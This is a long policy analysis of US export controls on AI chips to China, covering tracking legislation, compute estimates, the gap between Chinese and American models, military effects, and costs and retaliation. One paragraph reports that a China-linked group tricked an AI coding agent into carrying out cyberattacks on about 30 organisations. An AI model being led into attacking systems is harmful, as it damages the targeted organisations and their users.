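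The committee's version of the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Commerce could choose location signals, inspections or statements from the companies, so the bill is weaker than its reputation as a tracking law suggests. If Commerce wanted to do little, it could accept paperwork, which a smuggler can forge. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random, so a company could have time to prepare.

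The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine. The two statements could both be true, because making a chip answer a signal is easy, but nobody has yet tested how well the system would work against a government trying to defeat it.

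### Where a chip is and what it does

All these remedies concern where a chip is or who has it. A remedy that worked perfectly would show that a particular H100 had left Malaysia, and perhaps which company had let it leave, but not whether it was then used to recommend videos or to help a navy identify ships.

Measuring use directly is much harder. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with about 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Researchers haven't systematically tested this method on operators who try to hide what they are doing. Chips could also contain tamper-resistant meters that count their calculations, but Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

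Even a perfect meter would count calculations without showing what they were for. Training a model to find ships in satellite pictures looks much the same whether the customer is a fisheries agency or a missile unit, and both could use the finished model. Avellar and Grunewald don't rate either of their checks on use as highly effective. One compares a customer's stated plans with its normal business, and the other examines how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer. A company working secretly for the PLA could falsify the records that both checks depend on, and American auditors would need Beijing's permission to inspect those records inside China.

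## Have the controls slowed China's AI and its military use?

The controls have very probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. It is less clear that they have held back its AI models. The best Chinese model was only about three months behind the best American one in December 2026, and nobody knows how close it would have been without the controls. There is almost no public evidence that the controls have delayed a Chinese weapon or command system.

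Evidence about China's chip supply, the quality of its models or its army's use of AI doesn't settle the other two questions. A country short of chips can still train a few excellent models, and an army with excellent models can make little use of them. Some supporters of the controls are therefore wrong to conclude from China's chip shortage that its army is weaker, and some critics are wrong to conclude from a good Chinese model that China has all the chips it needs.

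### How much computing power does China have?

Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives the same ratio, about seven to one, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The estimates may differ in how they treat smuggled chips, or data centres that American companies own abroad.

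Figures like these can also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays an article in the South China Morning Post, estimates this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that China itself held about 2 million at the end of 2025, so renting may have added about 50% to that capacity. The 2027 forecast, published three weeks before the US government released its rule on renting, now looks too high.

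Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million, according to Somala and Bye (2026) in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*. They calculate that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Because Huawei makes fewer chips and they are weaker, their total computing power is about a twenty-fifth of that of Nvidia's chips. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal 750,000 H100s, only slightly more than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

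Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't fit as many transistors onto a piece of silicon as TSMC, because US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China. Chinese replacements probably won't be ready until after 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making its chips bigger and connecting up to 8,192 of them in one system. It also plans to start stacking layers of circuits in 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly start two years earlier. Much of Huawei's weakness therefore comes from the rules on chipmaking machines rather than the limits on Nvidia's sales.

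*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's buildings at a data-centre site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, have the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in operation, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye identified the buildings' cooling units in satellite images to calculate how much power the equipment inside could use, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably installed. Few sites in China are likely to be larger. The largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

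Horinger is still about 40 times as powerful as the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. If its chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's, they could repeat that training in about a day and a half. China can have far less computing power than the United States and still have plenty for military use.

Some of the gap would exist without the controls, because American companies spend far more. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power because of both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to the think tank Brookings. That is about nine times as much per company per year. But a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less to spend money on, and DeepSeek's Liang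 Wenfeng said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money.

CSET estimated that China accounted for about a quarter of world demand for AI chips around the time of the first rule, while China has received about 10 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022. The comparison is rough, and the American spending boom would have reduced China's share anyway, but the controls very likely explain a good part of the fall.

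Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba said that its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames the chip controls. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Chinese firms have also warned that they may cut their expansion plans. Companies would rather blame a late product on a chip shortage than on a technical failure, but they don't usually tell investors to expect slower growth without good reason. These warnings are good evidence that the latest tightening is hurting Chinese companies, but weaker evidence about the effect of the controls in the three years before it.

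The shortage also gives Beijing more reason to develop its own chips, according to experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Chinese state media describe quick progress. More than ten Chinese chipmakers had their hardware ready to run a new SenseTime model on the day of its release, according to Chen (2026) in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*. But running a small model is much easier than training a large one, and this model's name, SenseNova Loop-9B, suggests that it has only 9 billion parameters, few enough to fit on one high-end gaming card.

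### How far behind are China's models?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, measures the gap in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he finds the day when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of AI ability. (People can use a closed model only through services that its owner controls.) On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the beginning of September.

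The size of the gap depends a good deal on the date. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leading model when it first appeared in October (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models, because American companies had released stronger ones (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

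Averages over longer periods are steadier. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the most advanced models by an average of three months, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. Most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so these figures are a fair guide to China's public models, but they leave out models that laboratories keep private.

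The real gap is probably wider than three months. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 standard tests, found open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, thinks closed models also tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his views. Dan Wang puts the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months.

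Cybersecurity results matter more for military purposes than general scores do. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That estimate came out shortly before Kimi K3.1 Pro did. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

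A lag of a few months in AI can make a large difference to a hacker. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would have got less out of them.

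### The missing comparison

Researchers can't tell from a gap of three to seven months whether the controls have worked, because they can't observe how Chinese laboratories would have done if China had been free to buy whatever chips it wanted since 2022. The laboratories might have been that far behind anyway, in which case the controls have had no effect on their models, or they might have caught up if they had enough chips, in which case the controls are responsible for the whole gap.

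The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's estimate, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon faces no export controls at home, so a shortage of chips can't be the only reason a developer falls behind. But American companies may put less effort into the models they give away, since the leading companies keep their best models closed.

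The critics' case is stronger on the trend in the American lead. If computing power mattered as much as supporters of the controls think, that lead should have grown as US companies built ever larger data centres. Lambert called it "surprising" that the lead hadn't grown, especially from the second half of 2025.

A simple calculation shows why he might be surprised. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Suppose the amount needed falls to a third every year. A laboratory with a ninth of its rival's computing power could then match the rival's current model in two years, because a third of a third is a ninth. More generally,

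lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency).

If the amount needed fell to a sixth every year instead, the lag would still be about 15 months. Most of the measured gaps are less than half that long. Either the ninefold national ratio poorly reflects what individual laboratories have, or something else is helping the Chinese laboratories.

The controls have probably slowed China's AI without preventing its laboratories from building strong models. Most of a country's AI chips serve customers and run experiments, so a laboratory with fewer chips can still concentrate them on one important model. Chinese laboratories have also had legal, smuggled and rented chips, so the controls never cut them off completely. Published American research also helps them catch up with last year's best model. But Parrack argues that more computing power speeds up AI research too,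 because a laboratory can run more experiments at once. Chinese laboratories may therefore always be catching up with American ones that are advancing faster.

Distillation further complicates the comparison. A Chinese laboratory can train its own model on an American model's answers to a large number of questions, without needing the American model's parameters. The laboratory gets part of the benefit of the American company's research and computing while paying only for the queries. Some of the resulting model's ability therefore comes from chips in American data centres, so its score overstates what China could do alone.

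Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. Chinese developers released little that attracted attention for about two months in the late summer and autumn of 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. Some observers took this as proof that the Chinese had depended on distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on a Chinese news site, She Zongming (2026) treats the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October as the answer to that charge. Moonshot credits its own design innovations for its progress with Kimi K3. One new model can't settle the matter, because a laboratory could have collected the American models' answers before the defences were strengthened and used them afterwards.

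The next year may not settle the question either. American companies are restricting distillation just as the Commerce Department restricts chip rental, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names both measures among the causes. If the gap widens, it will be hard to tell whether Chinese laboratories were slowed by having fewer chips or by having fewer answers from American models to train on.

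The controls have also changed too often for anyone to measure their effect as a single policy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, which a recent change in American policy could shrink to 3.54-fold. Some of the difference between American and Chinese models also reflects different goals, since Brookings describes Chinese officials and companies as more interested in efficient models and wide adoption than in a race to build the most powerful model.

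### Is there evidence from the military?

There is very little direct evidence that the controls have slowed the Chinese military's use of AI. The closest thing to it is that some PLA orders for American equipment failed and buyers had to find new suppliers. Nobody has shown publicly that a weapon or command system arrived late, or worked worse, as a result.

In April 2026 the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State and Energy departments gave two House committees a classified briefing on how the controls had affected technology competition with China. The committees' chairmen, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, said afterwards in a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee that the controls on chips and chipmaking machines had "strengthened America's advantage in the AI Arms Race". They gave no evidence, as would be expected because the briefing was classified.

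The statement deserves some weight because the chairmen know things that outside researchers don't. But they mentioned no Chinese military system and did not include the Defense Department among the agencies they listed. Mast was also already promoting tighter controls. Their statement fits the public estimates of computing power well, but even if all of it is true, the PLA may not be any weaker.

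It may be too early to see an effect. Jennifer Kavanagh told Nikkei Asia, in comments that Defense Priorities republished, that the December 2024 controls were probably aimed at capabilities for 2035 rather than 2027. She thought the targets seemed to be AI that speeds up battlefield responses and allows shortcuts in developing new weapons. Officials might also have been targeting AI that adapts quickly enough to get past American defences. If she is right, the lack of visible delays in 2026 doesn't show that the controls have failed, but nobody can yet claim a military success for them either.

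A national chip shortage would not necessarily leave the PLA short of chips, because Beijing could order Huawei to supply it first. The delay to Tencent's model is therefore poor evidence that any PLA project is delayed. The shortage would affect the PLA mainly through its effect on the models that Chinese companies build.

Open-weight models weaken the link between slowing China's AI development and slowing its military use of AI, because the PLA can keep using models it has already downloaded. If a lack of chips delays Moonshot's next model by six months, the PLA loses only the improvements that model would have provided during those months. The delay may barely affect engineers who need a year to build and test a system around a model.

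Chinese hackers have even used a closed American model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. No public evidence shows that the group belonged to the PLA, but its attack shows a Chinese operation can use leading AI without Chinese chips or a Chinese model.

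The controls could matter more for running models than for obtaining them, because a downloaded model still needs chips to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, so the model needs two servers with eight H20s each, whereas V3 fits on one. An army can easily afford that for a few copies, but running thousands at once, to watch every satellite picture or search many programs for flaws, takes far more chips. The part of Parrack's argument that applies most directly to armed forces is that the country with more computing power can put more AI to work, even if the other side's models are nearly as good.

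Some cyberattacks are already cheap to build. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that developers had published but users hadn't yet received. An attacker with a modest number of chips could build many such attacks.

An army that wants to break into networks cares about what a model can do as well as the gap between it and the best models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June 2026. It also found that the gap had broadly held since July while openly available models had become more capable. Chinese hackers can therefore download a model that is about as good at these attacks as a leading American one was in June,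 even if the controls have kept China just as far behind.

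## What do the controls cost, and could they backfire?

The controls have cost American chip companies billions of dollars in sales and pushed Chinese companies towards Chinese chips that many would otherwise have ignored. Company accounts and shipment figures show both effects, although Beijing's own restrictions now account for part of them. China has also retaliated, most painfully by limiting exports of rare earths, and the controls have strained US relations with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Nobody has measured whether the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely, and the arguments on both sides are conjecture.

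### What Nvidia has lost

The clearest loss came in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion's worth. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. It expected to lose a further $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter (Fortune, 2025). Without the order, the H20 would have brought in roughly 15 per cent of the company's revenue in each of those quarters.

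The US government is responsible for only part of the losses since then. It began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025 and for the H200 in February 2026, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing (2026). Nvidia took another charge of $0.4 billion for H200s, and by the summer it had made only a fraction of the sales its licences allowed.

If China had kept a 15 per cent share of Nvidia's revenue, it would have brought in about $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Reuters reported that licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion, out of total revenue that Nvidia put at $115.8 billion. Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in May 2025 that China was a $50 billion market. But Nvidia could have earned the extra revenue only if it had more chips to sell, and it told investors in August 2026 that it was short of supply. Factory capacity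 not used for Chinese orders can often go to American ones, so Nvidia probably made up a good part of the "lost" revenue elsewhere. The 2025 write-down is a more reliable measure of the loss, because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it.

Nvidia received $19.7 billion from customers based in China and Hong Kong in the year to January 2026, about 9 per cent of its revenue, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). This figure counts customers by the location of their headquarters, so it includes revenue from chips that a Chinese server maker buys and then sells in servers in Europe.

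The chip industry's main argument about cost is that foreign sales pay for research, so a company that loses China will eventually lose its lead. Nvidia hasn't cut research so far. Its research spending rose 64 per cent in a year, to $7.1 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and it also spent $19.7 billion that quarter buying back its own shares. The argument is more plausible for the American companies that make chipmaking machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research each earned more than a third of their revenue in China in 2024, and neither has had anything like Nvidia's boom to make up for losing those sales.

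### Exporters without a boom

The best study of those other companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed paper by Crosignani, Silva and their co-authors, revised in February 2025. It looks at American suppliers whose Chinese customers the US government had put on one of its restricted lists. It compares each supplier's share price around the announcement with what normal market movements would have predicted. An earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found nothing unusual in the ten days before the news and a fall soon after it, which makes it fairly likely that the listing caused the fall.

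The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new buyers at home or in friendly countries. Their profits, employment and bank loans also fell.

The $130 billion figure comes from a study of controls on selected Chinese firms, while the 2022 rule applies to a whole country and a particular class of chip. CEPA, a Washington think tank, still presents the figure as the cost of the "new controls" in the race for advanced chips. The figure also measures a fall in market value, which reflects investors' guess about future profits, which may be too high or too low, rather than money that companies have already lost. The lower profits and employment are better evidence that the harm is real.

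Some of the cost falls on ordinary savers. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that American mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower and more volatile returns. Fund managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China, so an exporter can suffer before the government has listed any of its customers.

These studies show that the controls have costs, but none of them puts a value on the security the US gets in return, so they can't establish that the costs are too high.

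### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI in 2025, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have argued that refusing to sell to China mostly helps Huawei. A Chinese company that is free to choose will usually buy Nvidia's chips, because they are faster and its programmers already know Nvidia's CUDA software. If it can't buy Nvidia's chips, it buys Huawei's. Huawei then earns money for its next design, fixes the problems its customers report, and gets more programmers to write for its chips. Eventually it can offer a complete Chinese system to buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, and the United States loses those markets too. Nvidia wrote in its August 2026 filing that its exclusion from China had already "helped our competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems".

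The point about software is the strongest part of this argument. Programmers' reluctance to rewrite code now protects Nvidia, but it would protect Huawei once Chinese programmers had switched. Huawei said in September that it had turned its chip software, CANN, into a community-run open-source project, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst interviewed for the article, thinks Nvidia could face tougher competition in China even if Washington later eases its rules. He also said that many inference tasks don't need high-end chips.

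### Where the market-share figures come from

People who make this argument often say that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025. The two figures come from different sources, and the 95 per cent is Nvidia's own claim, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* points out. In Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the share had fallen from 95 per cent at the start of the Biden administration, in 2021, to 50 per cent. By October he put the share at zero.

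The 55 per cent comes from IDC, a research firm whose data Reuters reviewed for *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026). IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia supplied around 2.2 million of them and Chinese companies about 1.65 million, or 41 per cent. The number of cards is a poor measure of computing power, since an H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's. The brokerage Bernstein forecasts that Nvidia's share will fall from 66 per cent to 8 per cent in the coming years as Chinese suppliers meet about 80 per cent of demand, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%*.

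Nobody seriously disputes that Nvidia's share has fallen a long way, but the difference between Huang's figure and IDC's isn't a reliable measure of the drop. Neither figure separates the effect of American controls from the effect of Chinese ones.

### Beijing's own plans

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, made chips a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, and raised about 204 billion yuan for a second fund in 2019. Supporters of the controls say that Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out as soon as Huawei's chips were good enough, whatever Washington did, and that sales of American chips would have helped Chinese AI companies in the meantime.

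They are right about Beijing's intentions, but that doesn't refute Huang's argument. Before 2022 China had plenty of money for chipmaking but few customers for Chinese chips. CSET found no orders for high-end Chinese AI chips even in the PLA's 2020 purchase records. The controls gave Alibaba and Tencent a reason to try Huawei's chips that no government plan had given them. Beijing also invested more afterwards, with a third fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. A survey of 60 Chinese executives that Fortune (2026) described in July found many evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon, and concluded that China's drive to substitute local chips was "making progress". Nvidia's products were still popular with the executives.

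CEPA cites a study by American and Chinese financial experts which found that earlier US controls on dual-use technology, between 2007 and 2019, led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. This is some evidence that buyers invent more when they are cut off, but it doesn't show how well this works for advanced chips, where the buyer also lacks the machines to make what it has invented.

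Much of the disagreement depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of factories. If it is short of customers, each Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip, so selling holds Huawei back. If it is short of factories, it sells everything it can make, and each Nvidia chip adds to China's total computing power. At the end of 2026, factories look like the tighter limit. Tencent and Alibaba have warned that they can't expand as planned, and Huawei's manufacturer can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because companies build chip factories only when they expect to sell the chips.

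This is also a reason to judge the controls on chips separately from those on chipmaking equipment. Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has argued for selling China the chips while being stricter about the equipment. That would keep Chinese buyers on American designs and leave Huawei with the shortage that hurts it most. But it would also give Chinese AI companies, and through their models the PLA, a lot more computing power.

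### Beijing's refusal to be dependent

The dependence strategy also works only if China is willing to buy American chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and discouraged companies from buying the H20. By the end of the year Sacks himself said that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

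*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Beijing's ban on American AI chips and its energy subsidies of up to 50 per cent for companies that buy domestic ones. The subsidies help because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

Huang's defenders can answer that Beijing became this determined only after the United States showed it would cut off supplies. They are probably partly right. But that means the best chance to keep China dependent was before 2022, and going back to open sales wouldn't restore it, since Chinese officials now know that the next president could end those sales again.

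Even where China depends on American chips, this gives Washington less leverage than people tend to assume. A cut-off stops new deliveries, but the chips a customer already owns keep working for years. Washington also can't threaten a cut-off often, because each threat gives Chinese companies another reason to switch away from American chips.

### Rare earths and other retaliation

China has taken action against Nvidia for obeying American law. In September 2025, Chinese antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by offering them degraded chips, the only kind it could legally sell them. They said this broke the conditions on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Nvidia warned in its August 2026 filing that it could face fines or limits on its business in China. It also said that after American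 lawmakers proposed mandatory tracking features, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. The proposals put customers off even though they hadn't become law.

China's limits on mineral exports affect many more companies. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter jets. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in radar and some other electronics. The timing of the limits suggests that Beijing was responding to US measures.

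| Date | Chinese measure | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | The Dutch published limits on chipmaking machines a few days earlier |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | BIS restricted memory and chipmaking equipment the day before |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | President Trump announced worldwide tariffs two days earlier |
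| October 2025 | Much wider controls on rare earths | BIS extended the Entity List to listed companies' affiliates ten days earlier |

Three of the four measures followed technology controls. The other, in April 2025, followed tariffs and did the most visible damage in the United States. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that May because it couldn't get enough magnets. Critics are wrong to count this as a cost of the chip controls.

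In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It planned to deny permission for sales to foreign militaries and to review sales for advanced chips and military AI case by case. The requirement closely resembled the American rule that covers chips made in Taiwan with American tools. Three weeks later Trump met Xi, and each side suspended its newest controls for a year. As part of that deal, BIS paused its affiliates rule.

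Chinese retaliation can work. Beijing made Washington withdraw a technology control within six weeks, although the limits on AI chips stayed in place. It also found that restricting rare earths could hurt the American armed forces in particular, since an F-35 contains more than 400 kilograms of them, by a commonly quoted figure. The chip controls could therefore backfire by provoking retaliation that slows American weapons production.

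Using a model, the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about a hundredth of one per cent of the economy. A long cut-off of rare earths would probably cost far more. Supporters of the controls reply that China built its hold on minerals long before 2022 and used it against Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. They propose opening other mines and refineries, which will take years.

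China objected again in November 2026, when BIS restricted the renting of chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry told reporters that the new rule "departs from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Tao and Chi.

### The bill for allies

The sharpest complaint from an allied country came from Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced lithography machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had kept ASML from selling its best machines to China since 2019. Wennink told a Dutch newspaper in December 2022 that this had benefited American toolmakers. He said China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's sales and 25 per cent or more of the American companies' sales.

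The Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to restrict more kinds of equipment. Chinese chipmakers responded by hurrying to buy whatever ASML could still sell them, and China's share of the company's revenue rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. ASML would surely have sold more without the limits, but its accounts don't show the collapse that some predicted. Part of the cost may come later, once Chinese factories have used up their stockpiles or learned to make their own machines.

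The controls create uncertainty for South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make large amounts of memory in China, in factories that need American tools and parts. Washington exempted the companies for a year in 2022 and indefinitely in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the exemption, which it later replaced with permits that must be renewed every year. The companies will find it hard to plan factories that should run for decades under these changing rules.

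Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, shows how an ally can get caught between the United States and China. Its Chinese parent was on the Entity List, so the affiliates rule would have covered Nexperia too. According to court documents, American officials had told the Dutch that the company would almost certainly need to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions. It gave its own reasons and denied acting for Washington. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The chips were worth a few cents each and had nothing to do with AI, but carmakers as far away as Japan had to cut production.

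No one has published a convincing total for what the controls have cost allied countries. Their governments may think the cost is worth it, since Japan in particular has its own reasons to worry about China's armed forces. But they dislike having to refuse customers for the sake of American security while Washington sells China the H200.

### Taiwan and the chip factories

The most serious objection to the controls is that they could help cause the war they are meant to help deter. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and an invasion would probably stop production. That gives Beijing one reason not to invade, as long as Chinese companies need those chips. Thompson argues that cutting China off removes that reason. It could even give China a reason to attack, because destroying the factories would then hurt American AI companies more than Chinese ones.

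Some critics compare the controls with the US oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which cut it off that summer, and within five months Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Japan felt it had to act quickly, before its navy ran out of fuel. China can keep using the AI chips it has, and its own factories make more every year.

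China also still relies partly on TSMC, because the controls cover powerful AI chips but leave most others alone. Chinese customers provided roughly a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2025, when the phone maker Xiaomi launched a phone with a very advanced processor made by TSMC. The Communist Party has claimed Taiwan since 1949, almost four decades before TSMC existed. Access to Nvidia's chips is probably not among Xi's main reasons for or against a war. It could still matter a little, and nobody outside his circle knows how much.

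Supporters of the controls think a narrower military gap is the greater danger. If AI helps the PLA find American ships and break into American networks, Xi may come to believe that an invasion of Taiwan would succeed, which would make him harder to deter. Supporters think he is likely to wait as long as the PLA's systems are clearly worse than America's.

That account of deterrence is reasonable, but the controls could also make Xi less cautious. A country that expects to catch up has good reason to wait, while one that expects to fall further behind may decide that its best chance is now. The effect therefore depends on what Xi thinks the military balance will look like in ten years.

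Both arguments also assume that the chips make a large difference to military power. If they don't, the controls can't have done much to deter Xi or to provoke him.

### An arms race in AI

Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that an AI arms race between the US and China could have no winners, and called for cooperation instead. Controls whose stated aim is the largest possible lead make it harder to persuade Beijing to cooperate. Each side also tends to cite the other's programmes when it asks for money, as the Pentagon did when it used the size of China's fleet to justify thousands of drones.

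It is difficult to say how much the chip controls have contributed to the AI race between the US and China. The PLA adopted intelligentization as a goal in the 2010s, years before the first controls. Commercial competition between a handful of companies mainly drives the American effort, and it would continue without the controls. The controls have probably added to the mistrust between the two countries, but it's hard to believe they started the race.

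The controls' effect on talks is mixed too. When officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to complain about American restrictions. Two months later Beijing broke off separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American weapons sales to Taiwan. Yet the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons came that November, two years into the chip controls and two weeks before Washington tightened them again. China can evidently reach a narrow agreement on military AI while the controls are in force. It is unclear whether it would have accepted a broader one without them.

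## What happened when Washington allowed some sales again?

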